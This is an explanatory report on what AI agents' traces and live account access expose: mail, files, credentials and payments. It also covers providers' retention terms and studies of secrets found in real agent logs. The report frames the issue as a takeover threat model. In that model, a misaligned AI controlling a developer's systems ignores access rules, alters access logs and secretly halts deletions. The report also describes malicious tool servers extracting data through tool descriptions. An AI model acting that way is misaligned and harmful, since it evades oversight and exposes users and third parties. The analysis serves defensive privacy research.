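# What AI agents' logs reveal beyond chat: email, files and accounts as intelligence about firms and officials

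## What an agent's log holds that a chat log does not

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, with limited human steering. A tool can be any program or service that accepts requests, such as a mail search, a document store or a company's accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers sell agents that work inside a customer's email, files and business software. The provider, the company that runs the model, receives the text that the model reads. When models only answered messages, that text was whatever people chose to type or attach. When an agent works in an inbox, the provider also receives the emails it reads.

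In some AI takeover scenarios, a misaligned AI, a hostile insider or an intruder effectively controls an AI company's systems. How much power this compromised developer could gain from its customers' information depends on what its records contain and which customer accounts it can still open.

A chat log stores what a person typed or attached, along with the model's replies. The log of an agent's run, called a trace, records the instructions, model output, tool calls and tool results in order. A tool call is one request from the agent to a tool, with its arguments (such as search words) and the result that comes back.

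### The agent loop

To take an invented example, suppose that an official in a city's transport office types: "Prepare me for tomorrow's procurement meeting." The city is buying electric buses and three manufacturers have bid. The official has linked the agent to a work mailbox, a calendar, a staff directory, a document store and the city's finance system. The run might go like this:

1. The software around the model sends it the instruction and a list of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call: search the calendar for tomorrow.
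2. The software runs the search, adds the meeting entry to the text so far and sends everything to the model again. The model outputs a second call: search the mail for "bus contract".
3. Forty subject lines come back. The model requests the full text of nine threads.
4. One thread mentions an advance payment to a bidder. The model requests two attachments, then the directory entries of the people at the meeting, then the finance system's record of payments to that bidder.
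5. The model outputs no further tool call. It writes a one-page brief, and the loop ends.

The model only requests these searches. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers, the model outputs a structured request, and ordinary software carries out the operation and returns the result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before answering a single message.

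The official's instruction did not mention the advance payment or the bidder who received it. The agent based each request on the previous result. A person chooses which emails to paste into a chat, but an agent's searches return material the user did not select, some of which can be irrelevant.

All of this text has to reach the provider. A model can only summarise an email it has received as input, and before it produces a word, the servers that run it convert the whole prompt into tokens, the numbered fragments of text on which it computes. Even if the mail search ran on the city's own machines, the result still has to travel to the model. OpenAI's guide to linking models with outside services lists "sending sensitive data to OpenAI" among the risks that customers should weigh. But the software can trim a result before sending it, and a customer with enough hardware can run an open model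 itself. Codex, for instance, works with any server that follows OpenAI's interface, and a city that ran such a server would be its own provider.

The agent's software usually resends earlier results with every later request. Valente (2026) points out in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* that language models keep nothing between requests, so the software must rebuild the context each time. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. The bus example has six tool calls and seven requests to the model. The nine mail threads come back after the third call, so they go out in requests four through seven. More generally, if a run has *n* tool calls before the final answer, the provider receives the result of call *i* a total of *n* + 1 − *i* times.

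The provider learns nothing new from the repetition, but because of it the last request alone contains nearly the whole run. Anyone who obtained that request would have the calendar entry, the emails, the attachments and the payment record together.

Agents differ in how much of their history they resend. Ark, a small coding agent that Valente built for research, resends only its last four steps and a short summary of the files it has read and the searches it has made. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute. OpenAI also lets software send a reference to the previous response, and OpenAI's servers then supply the history. Bolin explains that Codex does not use this option, partly because OpenAI would have to store data for customers with zero data retention, an agreement that the provider will not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after processing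 them. An agent that needs its full history must either resend it at every step or leave it with the provider.

### What the trace adds

In the bus example the two records would differ roughly as follows.

| | Chat log | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Request and answer | The one-line instruction and the one-page brief | The same, plus every step between them |
| Calendar | The meeting's time and subject | The full entry, with attendees' addresses and the organiser's notes |
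| Mail threads | Two or three sentences of summary | Nine threads in full, with the older messages that people quoted below their replies, and the subject lines of 31 more |
| Attachments | The scores that the brief mentions | The whole scoring sheet and one bidder's confidential price offer |
| Contacts | The names of the people at the meeting | Their addresses, job titles and departments |
| Payment record | "One bidder received an advance in March" | The amount, the date, the bank account and the officer who approved it |
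| Third parties | Anyone whom the brief names | A bidder's sales manager, a city lawyer, a colleague who mentions sick leave: people who never used the product |

Even the material in the middle column is revealing. A good brief condenses the most sensitive points of a meeting, so a provider that held only the brief would know a good deal about the contract. The trace adds the underlying evidence, the material the brief left out, and other people's words. These additions fall into five kinds: messages, documents, credentials, transactions and the sequence of actions.

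**Messages** include email, workplace chat and the associated calendar entries and contact details. For example, OpenAI's older built-in connectors, which let an agent use outside accounts, can search a Gmail mailbox, fetch the most recent messages and read many emails in one call. For Microsoft Teams, they can search chats and channels and list a chat's members, which shows who belongs to which group without returning any messages.

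A file's name and location can reveal sensitive information even when the agent never opens the file. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026), a proposal for filtering what agents send to providers, gives the example of a file called "layoff_bob.pdf" in the "legal" folder of a company called Acme, on the computer of a user called Alice. Anyone who sees that line in a directory listing learns of a planned dismissal. Xia and Park distinguish such names, paths and addresses, which identify people and projects, from secrets that grant access to a system, because a scanner that looks for passwords will miss a file name. Codex by default sends the model the path of its working folder before the user's first message, and in Bolin's example that path contains his user name.

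**Credentials** are passwords, keys or access tokens that let whoever holds them enter an account or system. Unlike everything else in a trace, they are valuable for the access they give.

**Transactions** are payments, orders, bookings and changes to records. They show an amount, a date and a counterparty, which an email may mention only vaguely. An agent may also carry out the transaction. If the official then told the agent to postpone the meeting and release the second instalment, the trace would contain the instruction, the payment request and the finance system's confirmation.

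**The sequence of actions** has no counterpart in a chat log. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a full session log, in which each event has an identifier and a time. The events include the user's prompt, the model's chain of thought (the working text it writes before it acts), every tool call with its arguments and result, and the reply. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, all events that follow from one prompt share an identifier, so an administrator can reconstruct everything the agent did in response. Cowork also records whether the user approved or rejected an action or whether it ran on existing permissions. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) monitored coding agents in one small deployment, where sessions averaged 107 turns and the longest had 526.

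The sequence of steps in a log can show what someone is looking into, but the model may have chosen some of those steps itself. In the bus example, the model went from a mail thread to a search for payments to one bidder, which the official never asked for. An observer who read the trace as a record of the official's thinking would wrongly infer suspicion. The chain of thought can mislead in the same way, because it may contain the model's guess about what the official wants, and that guess may be wrong.

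A chat log can be richer in one respect, because people tell chatbots things they don't put in emails or files. The same official might ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague who seems too friendly with a bidder, or how to leave the civil service without losing a pension. The official is unlikely to mention such worries when giving an agent a quick task. A company that runs both the chatbot and the agent may hold both kinds of record about the same person.

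### When a credential enters the text

An agent needs a credential to open the official's mailbox, but the model does not need to receive it. Typically, the official signs in once with the mail service and approves the link. The mail service then issues an access token that grants limited access, and the software attaches the token to each request. If the model outputs "search the mail for 'bus contract'", it might get forty subject lines back, but the token never appears in the text the model reads.

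The provider may hold an access token even when the trace does not contain it. For remote connectors, Anthropic keeps the tokens in an encrypted vault and deletes them when the user disconnects. Extensions that run on the user's computer keep their credentials there. OpenAI's programming interface does not store the token, so the customer's software has to send it with every request. With both remote connectors and OpenAI's interface, the token reaches the provider's servers, so its absence from the trace does not show whether the provider could use it.

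Agents that write and run their own programs pose a harder problem, because a program often needs a key to reach an outside service. Anthropic and OpenAI both give the program a placeholder instead of the real key. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the agent's programs run, contains only the placeholder, and that the real key replaces it as the request leaves. In the sandboxes that OpenAI hosts, a command that prints the key also shows a placeholder.

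These arrangements protect registered credentials, but not a secret that turns up inside a tool result. Xia and Park describe a case from an audit of agent session logs in which a debugging command listed the programs running on a machine, and one of the command lines contained a key to a cloud service. Nobody had typed the key into a prompt, but it entered the text to be sent to the provider as ordinary output and stayed there for later turns. Anthropic's placeholder has a related gap. If a program uses the registered secret to obtain a temporary token, that token arrives in the sandbox unredacted, and a command that prints it would put it in the trace.

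Logs of office work can also contain secrets. Suppose a bidder's message in one of the nine threads contains the password to an online folder of technical drawings. When the agent reads the thread to write its brief, the password goes to the provider with the rest of the text. Finding out how often real logs contain such secrets would require measurement.

Agents that operate a web browser may work from pictures of the screen. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product since retired, that agent took screenshots of a remote browser, handed control to the user at a login page and took no screenshots while the user typed. OpenAI's newer cloud browser shows the user a form, and Notebookcheck reports that the password goes directly from the form to the remote browser. The model does not receive the password in either design, but the browser can stay signed in afterwards.

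### Who sees which part

The provider sees all of the model's input and output. It does not see what happens inside the tools, or the thousands of emails that a search did not return. The provider can still see the model's input and output when the tools run elsewhere. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which another company's machines can run the agent's programs while Anthropic still handles the model and the state of the session.

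The company that makes the agent product may not be the one that provides the model. If the city had bought its meeting assistant from a start-up that pays to use Anthropic's model, the start-up's software would assemble each prompt, run the tools and hold the credentials. The start-up could see more than Anthropic, including any part of a tool result that its software cut before sending the prompt. When OpenAI or Anthropic sells the agent itself, the same company makes the product and provides the model.

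The tool operator runs the service that receives the agent's tool calls. A mail service already has the official's mail, but it now also receives the agent's search terms and the time of each search. Less familiar operators pose more risk. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services. Each server supplies its own tool descriptions, which specify the information to include with each request. OpenAI warns that a malicious server can use these descriptions to extract sensitive data from anything in the model's context. For example, a malicious directory service could request "relevant background" with each name and receive passages from the official's mail.

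A gateway is a relay through which an organisation sends its requests to models, often to control cost or choose between them. It can record only the requests that pass through it. In the 93-day deployment that Hou and colleagues monitored, transcripts on the developers' machines recorded 6,775 requests and the gateway recorded 91. The other 98.7 percent ran under subscription log-ins, which bypassed the gateway. That was one group with 51 sessions, so the percentage means little elsewhere, but any organisation whose staff use subscriptions could have requests missing from its gateway log for the same reason. In a controlled run of 60 requests, the gateway's log showed that all of them had gone to a model called MiniMax-M2.7, while the agent's own transcript named Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so someone who had only the transcript would look for the data at the wrong company.

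The customer's own administrators can also see what agents do, though how much they see has changed with the products. Their compliance logs for the retired ChatGPT agent included the conversation but not individual actions. OpenAI kept browsing history and screenshots with the chat until the user deleted them, so the employer saw less than the provider did. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes traces of every run of every agent, which administrators can view. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a similar record for large customers, with one transcript per session, stored on Anthropic's servers, that includes prompts, responses, tool activity and the user's verified email address. For sessions on employees' own machines, Anthropic captures these transcripts only while the customer has the feature switched on, so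 a firm that turns it on to supervise its agents also creates a central copy of their work.

Other companies can also receive that copy. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists more than fifty outside products that can connect to the feed, including products from CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Developers who build their own agents may also send traces to a monitoring service. According to Grafana's *Data handling and privacy*, its service can store prompts, tool calls and tool results, but its ready-made links to coding agents send only metadata, such as tool names and timing, unless the user changes the settings.

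### Stored traces and live access

A trace covers one task. It becomes a stored trace if the provider keeps it after the task is done, for a period that varies by product and contract. In the bus example, the stored trace contains nine threads, two attachments and a payment record. Live access is the ability to read or act in a connected account now, including on material that no past task has touched. In the official's mailbox, it covers years of old mail and new mail as it arrives.

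A provider can have live access to a user's accounts without storing what it reads. xAI states that its assistant Grok reads a user's Gmail and Google Calendar in real time and that no mail or calendar data stays on xAI's servers. A provider can also keep records after its access ends, as when a user disconnects a mailbox but the transcripts of earlier tasks remain. Anthropic's ordinary connectors involve both access and records, because the company logs the parameters and responses of tool calls and holds the access token until the user disconnects. Anthropic says it uses stored credentials only to fulfil the user's requests, but the token would also work for a request the user never made.

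OpenAI has moved ChatGPT further towards live access. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, ChatGPT no longer offers the sync feature for connected apps, and members can connect Google Drive for live access to their files. OpenAI then holds fewer copies, but the link still reaches the current version of any file the permissions cover.

Anthropic explains that a user's permissions in an outside service determine what Claude can reach there, so a minister's connection gives access to more than a clerk's. The permissions an agent receives can also exceed what the task needs. When a connector does not specify the permissions it requires, Claude requests those that the service's login system publishes, which may be broader. OpenAI's older Gmail connector used a permission called "gmail.modify", which also allows changes to the mailbox, even for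 searching and reading. Workspace agents can run on a schedule, so they may use this access when no one is present.

Deleting records does not end live access. If the official deletes the conversation about the bus contract, the mailbox stays connected. Deleting the credential may not end access either. OpenAI warns programmers that removing a token from its vault neither revokes the original token nor stops a session that is already running. The customer has to revoke the token through the service that issued it.

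## What providers say they collect, keep and may read

Providers explain in help pages and privacy notices how long they keep traces and who may read them. They revise these pages often, and two pages from the same company can contradict each other.

### OpenAI's browsing agents

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf and took screenshots of the pages it visited. OpenAI kept Operator data for up to 90 days after a user deleted it, compared with 30 days for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI’s Operator saves deleted data months longer than ChatGPT* (2025).

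ChatGPT agent absorbed Operator and had the same 90-day limit for removing deleted data. Under OpenAI's terms for it, chats, browsing history and screenshots stay in the conversation history until the user deletes them. Deleting a chat also deletes its screenshots, and OpenAI removes both from its systems within 90 days. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, but under these terms an old session would still be in the account unless the user had deleted it.

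Suppose the transport official from the bus example ran ten agent tasks a week and deleted each one as soon as it finished. If OpenAI kept deleted tasks for up to 30 days, its systems could hold about 43 of them at any time, and with a 90-day limit about 129. If the official deleted nothing, the systems would hold 520 tasks after one year and 1,040 after two. For most people, the amount stored probably depends more on whether they delete their tasks than on how long the provider keeps deleted ones.

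ChatGPT Work, the replacement, arrived in July 2026. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, describe it as an agent for longer tasks that works across connected apps and files. Conversations that run in the cloud sync between the user's devices. The history of local conversations stays on the user's computer, but the model still runs on OpenAI's servers.

OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026, and *Introducing dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as always-on agents. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps that the user connects, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that these computers are in the cloud. ChatGPT agent produced a record when someone gave it a task or scheduled one. An always-on agent can add to its record all day,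 even on days when the user never opens ChatGPT.

Deleting a chat with a dot may not remove everything the dot has stored within 30 days. OpenAI's general consumer terms set that limit, and they may apply to dots, which are part of ChatGPT. But ChatGPT agent was also part of ChatGPT, and its limit was 90 days. A dot's computer may also hold files and signed-in sessions that are separate from any conversation.

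### Mail and files from connected apps

Once a user has linked a mailbox or document store to ChatGPT through a connector, which OpenAI calls an app, what ChatGPT reads there can end up in the conversation, and the conversation stays until someone deletes it. According to OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, disconnecting the app or archiving the conversation does not remove that data.

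Some of the information can also enter ChatGPT's memory, which carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next and has its own settings. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may remember relevant information from an app when memory is on, unless the app or source restricts this. The guide also describes tasks that start automatically when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives. If the official set up such a task, a bidder could start an agent run, and add to the stored record, by sending an email.

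On personal plans, OpenAI may train its models on information from connected apps if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Users have to turn this setting off themselves. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. The terms for ChatGPT agent were less consistent. OpenAI wrote in one passage that it would use personal subscribers' data to improve its models if they had opted in, but elsewhere on the same page it told them how to opt out.

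OpenAI has special rules for Google data. It states in *适用于 ChatGPT 的 Google 应用*, the Chinese version of a help page on connecting Google services, that it does not directly train its general models on data from connected Google apps or on anything derived from that data. The exceptions are conversations the user submits as feedback, material the user pastes or uploads by hand, and whatever appears in ChatGPT's replies.

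The exception for replies is large when an agent's job is to summarise. In the bus example, the rule would keep the nine mail threads out of training, but not the one-page brief, which is a reply, or the scores and advance payment it mentions.

The Chinese page also says that ChatGPT may build a synced index of a connected Google account and delete it within 30 days of disconnection. As of August 2026, OpenAI's English version says that an ordinary connection does not automatically create a personal index. The Chinese text is probably out of date, since OpenAI has dropped the sync feature for ordinary connected apps. Still, users checking whether OpenAI held a copy of their mailbox would have found different answers in the two versions.

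### Google's and Meta's agents

Unlike OpenAI, Google already runs the mailbox, calendar and photo library that many people would connect to an assistant. Its own assistant, Gemini, gives it new uses for data it already stores. Google explains in *About personalization with Connected Apps* that it uses this data to create "personal insights" about users, their relationships and the people in their world. Depending on the settings, Google can infer who someone knows and where they have been by linking faces in their photos with locations and times. It also uses the data to improve its services, including by training generative AI, and people may review it.

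The legal website Terms.Law lists the retention periods for personal Gemini accounts. By default, Google deletes activity after 18 months, and users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off. If they stop Gemini from saving activity, Google still keeps their chats for 72 hours. Google keeps chats it selects for human review for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It separates these chats from the account before trained reviewers at outside companies see them.

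OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account, which it may keep even after the user deletes them. De-identification protects people better when the text is a question about cooking than when it is an agent's trace. Without the account name, the official's nine mail threads would still contain senders, recipients and signatures. The provider would also have to remove identifying details from the content, which may be hard in a long email exchange about one city's bus contract.

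For personal accounts, the terms compare as follows.

| Product | What the provider keeps | How long | Use for training | When people may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, retired (OpenAI) | Chats, browsing history and screenshots | Until the user deletes them, then up to 90 days | Yes, unless the user opts out | Abuse or security incidents, support, legal matters, model improvement |
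| ChatGPT with connected apps (OpenAI) | Conversations, including app data used in them | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, unless the user opts out; some connected sources are exempt | The same four purposes |
| Gemini (Terms.Law) | Chats and other activity | 18 months by default; 72 hours with saving off; up to three years for chats selected for review | Yes, depending on settings | Review of selected chats, separated from the account |

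Meta's agent, Muse, competes directly with OpenAI's dots. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both can reach a user's emails, logins and calendar events. Mark Zuckerberg presented Muse as designed for privacy and security from the outset, and Sam Altman pledged, when announcing dots, to set a new privacy standard for frontier AI, according to Le Fil IA's *Les créateurs d'agents IA promettent de protéger la vie privée* (2026), a machine-written French summary of an article in The Verge. Neither statement commits the company to a retention period or to any limit on who may read the data.

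### When staff may read the content

OpenAI's consumer terms, as of early December 2026, allow a limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors to view user content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshoot a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models. Users can opt out only of the last purpose. OpenAI says it restricts access to people who need it, trains them in privacy and security, and logs every access. It may also send selected portions of content to contractors for safety work and for data annotation, in which people label examples, often for training.

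On the same page, OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed or used. That advice is hard to follow when an agent chooses which emails to read. The bidder's sales manager and the colleague on sick leave never agreed to OpenAI's terms and may not know an agent has read their messages.

### Business contracts

On business plans, the organisation's administrators make many of the choices that consumers make for themselves. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or from its programming interface (API), though an organisation can choose to share data. For ChatGPT agent, this default explicitly included data the agent accessed during its sessions.

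Providers do not always store data for less time under business terms. In Google Workspace, Google's office suite, administrators can have Google keep prompts and responses from the built-in Gemini features for anywhere from 90 days to indefinitely. For the separate Gemini app, the maximum is 36 months. Administrators can also forbid employees from deleting their conversations. A city government with a duty to preserve public records might well choose the longest setting, and Google's servers would then hold years of its officials' requests.

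OpenAI also encrypts business conversations in storage and in transit, according to its *Data governance and compliance*. Encryption protects them from someone who steals a disk or taps a cable, but gives little protection against OpenAI itself, whose servers must still read the text.

The type of account determines which terms apply, whatever the content. If a city official links the city's mailbox to a personal ChatGPT subscription, consumer terms govern the city's email, and they allow OpenAI to train on it by default. OpenAI lets Enterprise customers block personal workspaces from connecting accounts under the organisation's email domain. But customers have to request the block from OpenAI's support team, and it works only for some apps and does not automatically end existing connections.

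Coverage can also vary by feature within one contract. US hospitals sign a special agreement with companies that process patient data for them. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, that agreement does not cover tasks that start when a message arrives, so OpenAI turns these tasks off by default and tells customers not to use them for patient information.

Companies that build their own agents usually reach the model through the API. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Customers can have some material stored for longer for their software to reuse. Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and keeps the option to save responses on its servers off, even if the customer's software tries to turn it on.

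In *Your data*, a guide for programmers, OpenAI reserves the right to keep image and file inputs in rare cases. This exception matters for agents because a browser agent that works from screenshots receives much of its input as images.

Providers disagree about how much they need to keep to catch misuse. Anthropic requires 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, while OpenAI is testing a system that would alert it to misuse without showing its staff the content. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI would leave the evidence with the customer and hold only the alert.

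### Copies that go to tool operators

A provider's terms cover only the provider's own copy of the data. When ChatGPT sends information to an outside app, the app's operator handles it under its own terms and privacy policy, which OpenAI shows the user before the app is connected. If an official later deletes the conversation, OpenAI's 30-day deletion limit does not apply to the operator of a staff directory or travel-booking service that received part of it.

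An app's operator may receive more than the user's request. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the design service Canva to make a flyer for "my business", and the app may draw on earlier conversations and ChatGPT's memory to find out that the business walks dogs. The same mechanism could give an outside scheduling tool more sensitive information, such as which procurement an official is working on. Apps may also see the user's IP address, device type and approximate location.

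ChatGPT can also use what it reads in one app to write its web searches. If it found the name of a little-known bidder in the official's email and searched for the company, the search service would receive that name, possibly weeks before the city announced the bidders. OpenAI's promise not to train on business data would not affect that search.

### The New York Times order

Providers' deletion terms usually make an exception for legal obligations, and in 2025 a court order triggered that exception on a very large scale. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI over copyright asked the court to make the company preserve user content it would otherwise delete, arguing that the content might contain evidence for their case. The court agreed and ordered OpenAI to stop deleting it.

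OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives one party's account of the order. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under zero data retention. Team was a plan for small companies, so the order covered some paying business customers.

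OpenAI asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to the district judge. Meanwhile, it stored the preserved data separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team open it. Its obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, and it no longer had to hold conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. But the Times still wanted some data from April to September 2025. In late October OpenAI was still storing that data and had no plans to give it to the newspaper or the court.

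OpenAI does not discuss agents separately in its account, but the order must have covered some of their traces. Any start-up that built a mail assistant on the API without zero data retention sent OpenAI the text of its customers' emails as ordinary input. The order covered those emails, even if the people who wrote them had never had an OpenAI account.

The exemption for zero data retention held because OpenAI had never stored that content and so had nothing to preserve. Every other customer relied on OpenAI to delete data on schedule, and a judge could suspend those deletions.

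### Written terms and a compromised developer

These documents set out what providers may do and what they promise to do. A user can learn from them that authorised staff may open screenshots to investigate abuse, but not how often staff have done so or whose screenshots they opened. The documents also don't show what a typical agent session contains or whether the deletion software works as described. To find out, researchers would need the logs themselves, an outside audit or the record of a breach.

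If a developer is compromised, deletion terms offer stronger protection than rules about training and staff access. Those rules work because employees follow them and the company checks that they do. A misaligned AI or an intruder in control of the systems would have no reason to obey them, and might be able to alter the access log as well. But neither could read data that had already been erased. If OpenAI's software erases data on time, the 30-day and 90-day limits cap how much deleted material an attacker could still find on the first day.

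Deletion policies do less to protect data created after someone takes control of a provider's systems. In 2025 OpenAI stopped erasing deleted chats for months under a court order, which it announced publicly. Someone who had secretly taken control of the same systems could also stop the deletions, and users would still see their chats disappear from the screen.

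## What has been found in real agent logs

Few researchers have studied the logs of agents doing real work, and nearly all of those logs come from programmers. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex save a transcript of each session on the user's machine, so programmers can study these transcripts without a provider's help.

### Ordinary chats as a baseline

Chat logs alone already contain much personal information. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model labeled the volunteers' 1.24 million messages and flagged 34.5 percent as containing personal information. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned jobs or education, and 1.87 percent (about 0.65 percent of all messages) concerned account credentials.

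*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied 300 users in the United States and four European countries. It found personal data in 35 percent of conversations and 22 percent of turns (a turn is one message and its reply). Health, family and business projects were among the most common subjects. These rates are approximate because a model labelled the conversations, and people who checked a sample found that its labels for personal data were right 79 percent of the time.

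Chats also reveal things that users never state. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people described themselves outright and had a model guess their country and gender from the rest. It got the country right for 95 percent of the Indian users but only 53 percent of the Pakistani users, and the gender right for only half of the women.

### Credentials in one developer's sessions

The most detailed count of secrets in working transcripts comes from *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026), a proposal from Intel for keeping trustworthy records of agents' work. Khan and K S searched every transcript from the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on one developer's workstation. The 45 sessions ran from late April to early October 2026 and covered chip testing, web portals, data pipelines and documentation. They contained 2,336 typed prompts and 20,577 tool calls.

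The search looked for the standard formats of GitHub, Amazon and Slack access tokens, for the opening lines of private keys, and for code that sets a password. It matched 1,326 records in 16 of the 45 sessions. Of these, 44 were the developer's prompts, 654 were the agent's messages and 628 were the arguments of tool calls, so someone who read only the developer's prompts would have missed 97 percent of the matches.

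Khan and K S counted these records on the developer's machine, but the agent's messages and tool arguments had also passed through the provider's servers, because they are model output.

The search produced 208 high-confidence matches, but they came from only five tokens, which appeared about 42 times each on average. The developer may have typed all five, after which the agent kept repeating them. In that case, someone with only the prompts could have obtained every token. Khan and K S do not report where each secret first appeared, so their figures show only how widely an agent can spread a secret through its log.

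Credentials turned up in more tool calls than prompts, mainly because there were nearly nine tool calls for every prompt. The rates differed less, with matches in about 3.1 percent of tool calls and about 1.9 percent of prompts.

The breakdown has no entry for tool results, and the three places listed account for all 1,326 records. Tool results can still contain secrets. *SlotGuard* describes a key that entered a log through a debugging command, and *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same route for skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code. When a skill prints a credential, the model receives it as input, and detectors built to scan source code do not cover that channel.

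Pattern matching also flags harmless text and misses real secrets. Roughly 1,100 of the records matched only looser patterns, and these could include a line of code that sets a password to "example". The search would miss a confidential price, or a colleague's message saying that the password is the name of the office dog.

At least some of the credentials probably still worked, because Khan and K S write that their owners must replace them before anyone shares the transcripts more widely. Anyone who finds a working key in a stored trace can use it to get into another system, even if the provider never had a connection to that system.

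Shared files also link the transcripts. In 24 pairs of sessions, the agent read a file in the later session that it had last changed in the earlier one, a median of 8.8 days before. A provider that kept traces for 30 days would hold both sessions in at least half of these pairs, and could follow a project from one to the next. All five months of transcripts came to 72.6 megabytes, small enough to send as a few email attachments.

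### How much of the text comes from tools

Larger collections show that the ratio of tool calls to prompts in the Intel sessions was not unusual. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) gathered 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. They mostly wanted to learn how to run coding agents more cheaply. Sessions averaged 9.2 typed requests and 101 tool calls. Each request led to an average of about nine calls to the model and 10.8 tool calls.

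For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who publish both their code and their agent transcripts. The three collections have similar ratios.

| Collection | Sessions | Typed prompts | Tool calls | Tool calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and K S | 45 | 2,336 | 20,577 | 8.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4,265 | About 40,000 | 432,510 | 10.8 |
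| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 | 229,000 | 1,996,558 | 8.7 |

A few long runs raise these averages. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, half of all requests led to two tool calls or fewer, and at least a quarter led to none. But one request in ten led to 30 or more, and one in a hundred led to at least 113. Most of what a provider receives from tools therefore comes from a minority of requests.

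Zhu and colleagues also measured how much new text came from each source. To exclude re-sent text, they took the growth in the model's input at each step and subtracted the model's previous output. Steps that followed a tool result added 398.4 million tokens, compared with 31.8 million for steps that began with a user's message. Tools supplied about 93 percent of the new text, and the share was nearly identical for Claude Code and Codex.

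Tool calls returned about 920 tokens on average and user messages added about 940, so the imbalance comes almost entirely from the number of tool calls, as with the credentials at Intel.

The 93 percent figure for the tools' share is probably a little too high. The method compares each step with the one before, so it appears to leave out the first step of every session, which contains the user's opening message. The median session had one request, so in many sessions the count would miss everything the user typed. Including opening messages would lower the tools' share to about 92 percent if they were as long as later ones, and to about 85 percent if they were ten times as long. A smaller error is that the method counts messages users send while the agent is working as text from tools.

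These figures measure the volume of text, not its sensitivity. Zhu and colleagues removed all messages and tool output before releasing their data, keeping only the lengths. Baumann and colleagues released the text after removing personal data and credentials, but did not report how much of either they found.

### Secrets in published and donated sessions

Several providers return a model's chain of thought only in encrypted form, so even the person who ran the agent cannot read that part of its log. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered this hidden text from agent sessions that developers had put online. They found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal emails in genuine user sessions. Some of the personal data came from the model's memory rather than the user's input. Developers who checked their transcripts before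 publishing them could not have found and removed secrets in the encrypted text.

Such secrets were rare relative to the amount of text. Panfilov and colleagues examined 315,320 passages of hidden reasoning, some of which did not come from genuine users, and found 182 credentials, about one per 1,700 passages. But people had chosen to publish these sessions, and private ones could well contain more.

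People also give agents secrets directly. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes 230,935 sessions from a security-testing agent that sends its logs to its maker, Alias Robotics, unless the user opts out. In 1,059 sessions, or 0.46 percent, the user had pasted at least one credential into a prompt. Keys for OpenAI's services came from 112 different usernames. In 1,758 sessions, users leaked the names of internal servers, storage folders or customer sites by pasting them.

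A chat log would have captured all of these, because the users entered them by hand. The scan covered only prompts, so it missed any secrets in the agents' own messages and tool calls. The figure of 0.46 percent of sessions is hard to compare with the 36 percent at Intel, where the search covered more of the log and the result depended on one person's habits. Alias Robotics has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells models for security work, and Mayoral-Vilches argues that customers should run such models on their own machines.

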